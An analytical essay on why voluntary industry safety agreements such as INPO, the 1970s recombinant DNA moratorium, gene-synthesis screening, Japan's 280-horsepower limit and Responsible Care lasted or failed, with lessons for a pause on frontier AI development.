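Brazil's soy traders left their agreement when they would have lost tax benefits by staying. American nuclear operators, by contrast, would risk losing their insurance if they left the industry's safety body, and none has ever left. Biologists in the 1970s, DNA suppliers, Japanese carmakers and chemical companies also kept their agreements for as long as planned or for at least 15 years. Some of these agreements lasted mainly because members gave up very little.

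### Nuclear operators as hostages

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites research that found electric utilities as a group lost market value after the accident. That December, the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set safety standards and inspect plants. Its founding chairman said an accident at any plant could affect every operator, making each "a hostage of each other licensee".

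Sharing the loss does not by itself make an operator careful. Suppose an accident would cost each of 26 operators 100, and one of them can save 2 by skipping maintenance, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. That operator saves 2 and adds only 1 to its own expected loss, so it skips the maintenance. This adds 25 to the combined expected loss of the other 25 operators, so they have a strong reason to monitor it. A penalty of just over 1 would make skipping the maintenance unprofitable.

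INPO's inspections let them do this. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies after the 2010 spill. It found that INPO inspected every site every two years with about 20 people, many on loan from other operators. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the operators' chief executives and showed them every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

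Bad grades also cost money, because the operators insure their plants through a jointly owned company that charges more for sites with lower grades. An operator that left INPO would have to show this insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight elsewhere, and the insurer's board would quickly consider ending the operator's cover. Jack Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, points to another financial tie. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the bill if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance will pay, so they in effect insure each other.

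The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can also close a plant. If INPO learns that an operator has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO makes sure the regulator finds out, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025). In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy INPO, and the regulator eventually shut the plant. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988.

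More than three years passed between the first warnings and the dismissals. That delay did not threaten the agreement, because a plant cannot gain a lasting lead over others by being run carelessly for three years. An AI developer that broke a pause might gain such a lead in much less time.

INPO membership costs operators little. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour would lose about as much, $960,000, in one day of unplanned shutdown. Lending staff and making repairs cost more than dues, but better maintenance also prevents shutdowns. The typical American plant now produces more than 93% of the electricity it could.

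An operator can therefore forecast quite accurately what it would save by neglecting maintenance for a year. The agreement has still lasted 47 years, probably because the saving is small and the likely penalties are large. For most of that time, many operators also sold electricity at regulated prices in separate territories, so they could not take each other's customers. INPO reports that operators still share safety information even where they now compete.

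American nuclear plants have become much safer since the 1980s, but federal regulation changed over the same period, so INPO cannot take all the credit. The economists Wolak and Taylor include INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons the nuclear industry has managed risk better than banks have. The Union of Concerned Scientists has sometimes criticised INPO's inspections as too lenient and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

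The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that oil companies could copy INPO exactly, because they used more varied technology than nuclear operators and might not want inspectors from rival companies to see it. The companies would also need assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. AI developers have the same concerns, which is one reason to use independent evaluators instead of rivals' employees. The commission also warned against giving a role like INPO's to a trade association that lobbies. An industry representative had told the commission that the American Petroleum Institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator".

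### A moratorium with a way out

The closest precedent for a research pause lasted only about seven months. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

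Berg and his colleagues also explained in the letter how the moratorium might end. They proposed an international meeting early the next year and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write safety guidelines. The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

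By most accounts, scientists kept to the moratorium, although nobody inspected their laboratories. Academics had little to gain from a secret experiment, because they earned credit by publishing, which would have exposed the breach. A laboratory that waited lost a few months of work on some projects but could continue with the rest.

Once its guidelines were in place, the NIH could punish scientists who broke them. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without the required approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. Frontier AI developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has similar power over them.

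The possible gains from this research were large but very hard to predict. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method, which eventually earned about $255 million in licence fees. No biotechnology industry yet existed to compete for such gains. This is the only one of the five cases in which members clearly could not predict their gains, and the agreement held. But its members also expected a decision within months, which would make almost any pause easier to keep.

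A pause on AI would be harder to end in this way. The biologists could resume most work by using safer laboratories and weakened bacteria, and they already knew roughly how to provide both. AI developers do not know how long it would take to make a much more capable model safe, so they could set a date to review a pause but could not promise that it would end then.

### Screening orders for DNA

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order from sequences their customers send. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, which drew attention to the danger that someone could build a pathogen this way. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to check every order and the customer placing it. Together they had 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis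 companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009).

The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) reports that before joining, a company must show that it can screen orders, but it does not have to pass another test. A member could therefore become careless without the others noticing.

Members have little reason to cheat, because screening has become cheap. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free screening tools and several commercial ones. A company that stopped screening would save some staff time and might win a few customers who dislike answering questions. It can estimate these gains fairly well, but they are small compared with the harm to its business if it supplied DNA for an attack.

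Companies outside the agreement are a bigger problem than cheating. Suppose members have 80% of the market and catch 90% of dangerous orders. They would stop 72% of attackers who chose a supplier at random, but none of those who looked for a supplier that did not screen. A voluntary agreement can therefore last many years and cover most of an industry without preventing the disaster it is meant to prevent. The same would be true of an AI pause if one developer outside it could build a catastrophic model.

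A law could bind these outsiders, and AEI reports that many companies favour mandatory screening. It may overstate their support, because some of its evidence comes from scientists who had already spoken in favour of such a law. But companies that already screen would gain from the law, because their less careful competitors would have to pay for screening too.

Government guidance has supported the agreement without fully replacing it. A US framework was due to tighten screening from 13 October 2026 by having providers check stretches of DNA as short as 50 nucleotides (DNA letters), according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Providers* (2025). But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, so this deadline may no longer apply.

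### 280 horsepower on paper

Starting in 1989, Japanese carmakers agreed not to advertise more than 280 metric horsepower (276 in American units) for any car they sold in Japan. They wanted to avoid competing on power in a country with a top speed limit of 62 miles an hour, according to a 2004 Car and Driver article quoted in The Autopian's *Electric Family Cars Are Becoming Too Powerful*.

A carmaker that advertised more horsepower than the agreement allowed would have revealed its violation immediately. But the agreement limited advertised horsepower more than actual horsepower. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* reports that Nissan's Skyline GT-R, officially within the limit, produced closer to 320 horsepower, about 16% over the limit. Enthusiasts could learn this from independent tests, so Nissan could sell the extra power without advertising it.

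Carmakers also made a few open exceptions. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman's Agreement Explained* describes a special version of the Skyline with 395 horsepower and a limited-edition Subaru with 296. Other companies did not abandon the limit on their ordinary models in response, perhaps because so few people could buy these cars.

Carmakers could forecast the gain from breaking this agreement better than most AI developers can forecast theirs. They knew how much power their engines produced, and they could see from foreign rivals what buyers would pay for it. They also expected that if one company broke the limit, the others would follow, so none could hope to keep an advantage for long. These expectations may have helped the agreement last 15 years, though it probably helped at least as much that the agreement was easy to evade.

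The agreement ended when its original purpose lost support. In July 2004 Itaru Koeda, chairman of the carmakers' association, said it had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, and called for an end to the limit. On 7 October Honda (2004) announced a new Legend saloon with 300 horsepower. Car and Driver reported that Honda had broken the agreement, but Koeda had already called for the limit to end. Other carmakers were preparing more powerful cars too.

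AI developers could evade a pause in a similar way if it limited only a number they reported themselves, such as the computing power used for training.

### Members that polluted more

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, introduced Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that had begun in Canada. The association required all its members to join.

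The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel members that ignored the codes, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a test of whether the programme worked.

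King and Lenox used a government register of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The members were large companies and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business.

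The table shows how much more members improved each year than non-members, in standard deviations of this measure. A negative number means members improved more slowly.

| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Difference for members | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Between companies | −0.045 | Yes |
| Between plants | −0.021 | Yes |
| Within the same company over time | −0.070 | No |
| Within the same plant over time | −0.009 | No |

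The estimates in the last two rows adjust for lasting differences between companies or plants, but they rely only on the few that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, and stronger evidence that membership did not speed it up.

Members were also more polluting than similar companies when the programme began. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists adverse selection among the problems of such programmes, meaning that poor performers have the most to gain from joining. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked worse partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

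The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by only about 2. Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

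*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), a later study, found a clearer harmful effect. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the kinds of company that chose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, at a time when average pollution was falling by 4% a year.

The same researchers found in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method gave a much smaller reduction, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The findings on accidents and pollution are compatible, because an accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas people outside the company bear most of the harm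 from routine pollution. Members may have restrained themselves mainly where it was already in their interest.

In 2005 the American Chemistry Council made outside certification compulsory for members of its Responsible Care program. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 member and non-member facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. They did not study pollution, which certification may still have reduced. Nearly 1,200 member facilities now undergo outside audits, according to the Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

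Companies had a good reason to stay in Responsible Care even if it did not make them cleaner. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the others more after Bhopal and less after the programme began. Membership may have reassured investors and the public.

The White House accord on AI could last for the same reason, since its six members could pass every audit for decades without slowing down.

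### Comparing the agreements

The table compares these five cases with the three agreements that collapsed and with AI developers' commitments. The scores are judgements based on each agreement's history, and some could reasonably be higher or lower. "Gain" means what a member could gain by breaking the agreement, and "shared loss" means how much one member's misconduct would hurt the others.

| Agreement | How long it lasted | Size of gain | Predictability of gain | Detection | Punishment | Parties | Shared loss | Legal backing |
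|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 47 years so far | Small | High | Strong | Strong | 22 | High | Strong |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | 7 months, as planned | Small at the time | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Many laboratories | Moderate | Weak at first, then funders' rules |
| Gene-synthesis screening | 17 years so far | Small | Moderate | Weak | Weak | 5, later 23 | Moderate | Partial |
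| 280-horsepower limit | 15 years | Moderate | High | Strong for advertised power | Rivals would follow | About 10 | Low | None |
| Responsible Care in the US | 37 years so far | Small | High | Weak at first | Weak | 130 to 160 in the 1990s | Moderate | None |
| Spirits advertising ban | 48 years on television | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Most large distillers | Moderate | None |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 4.5 years | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak | 43, later over 140 | Low | Hostile |
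| Amazon Soy Moratorium | 19.5 years | Moderate | High | Strong | Moderate | Main traders | Moderate | Hostile at the end |
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | 2.4 years | Large | Moderate | Weak | Weak | 1 | High | None at first |
| White House AI accord | 2 months so far | Small | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | 6 | High | Political support only |
| Joint AI pause | Never agreed | Large | Moderate | Weak | None yet | At least 4 | High | Antitrust obstacles |

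An agreement's survival is most closely associated with how little its members would gain by leaving. Members of the three older agreements that are still running would all gain little. The gain was larger in the agreements that collapsed, although some of those also lasted for decades. A small gain can mean either that an agreement's rules are easy to comply with or that they are too weak to matter, so the fact that members stay for a long time does not by itself show that anyone is safer.

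The predictability of the gains from leaving does not distinguish the agreements that lasted from those that failed. Nuclear operators and soy traders could both forecast much of what they would gain by breaking their promises, but only the soy traders abandoned theirs. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the only agreement where these gains were hard to predict, and because it was short by design, it is a poor test of whether unpredictable gains would keep members in.

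Legal backing also seems to matter. A regulator can close a nuclear plant that ignores INPO, while public authorities gave banks and soy traders reasons to leave their agreements. But the spirits ban and the 280-horsepower limit lasted many years without legal force, so a lack of legal backing may weaken an agreement less than active opposition from authorities.

The spirits ban, the horsepower limit and the soy moratorium all ended even though members could detect a defection quickly. When one company broke the spirits ban or the horsepower limit, the others mostly followed, and the soy traders left together. INPO combines strong detection with strong punishment, which may explain why its members accept intrusive inspections. The number of parties matters less than theory suggests, since Responsible Care kept well over 100 companies while about ten carmakers gave up their horsepower limit.

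These patterns are weak evidence because the table has only 11 cases, hand-picked from well-documented ones. Agreements that failed within weeks, or that companies never managed to sign, seldom leave much of a record. Anyone who scores these cases also knows how they ended, and may therefore rate punishment as stronger in the agreements that succeeded. INPO has nearly every helpful feature, so we can't tell from its history which ones it needed.

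Of the commitments in the table, only Anthropic's promise and the proposed joint pause give a developer a lot to gain by breaking it. No other industry in the table asked its members to stop improving their main product while customers were rushing to buy it, so the other agreements can't show how strong the inspections and penalties for an AI pause would have to be.
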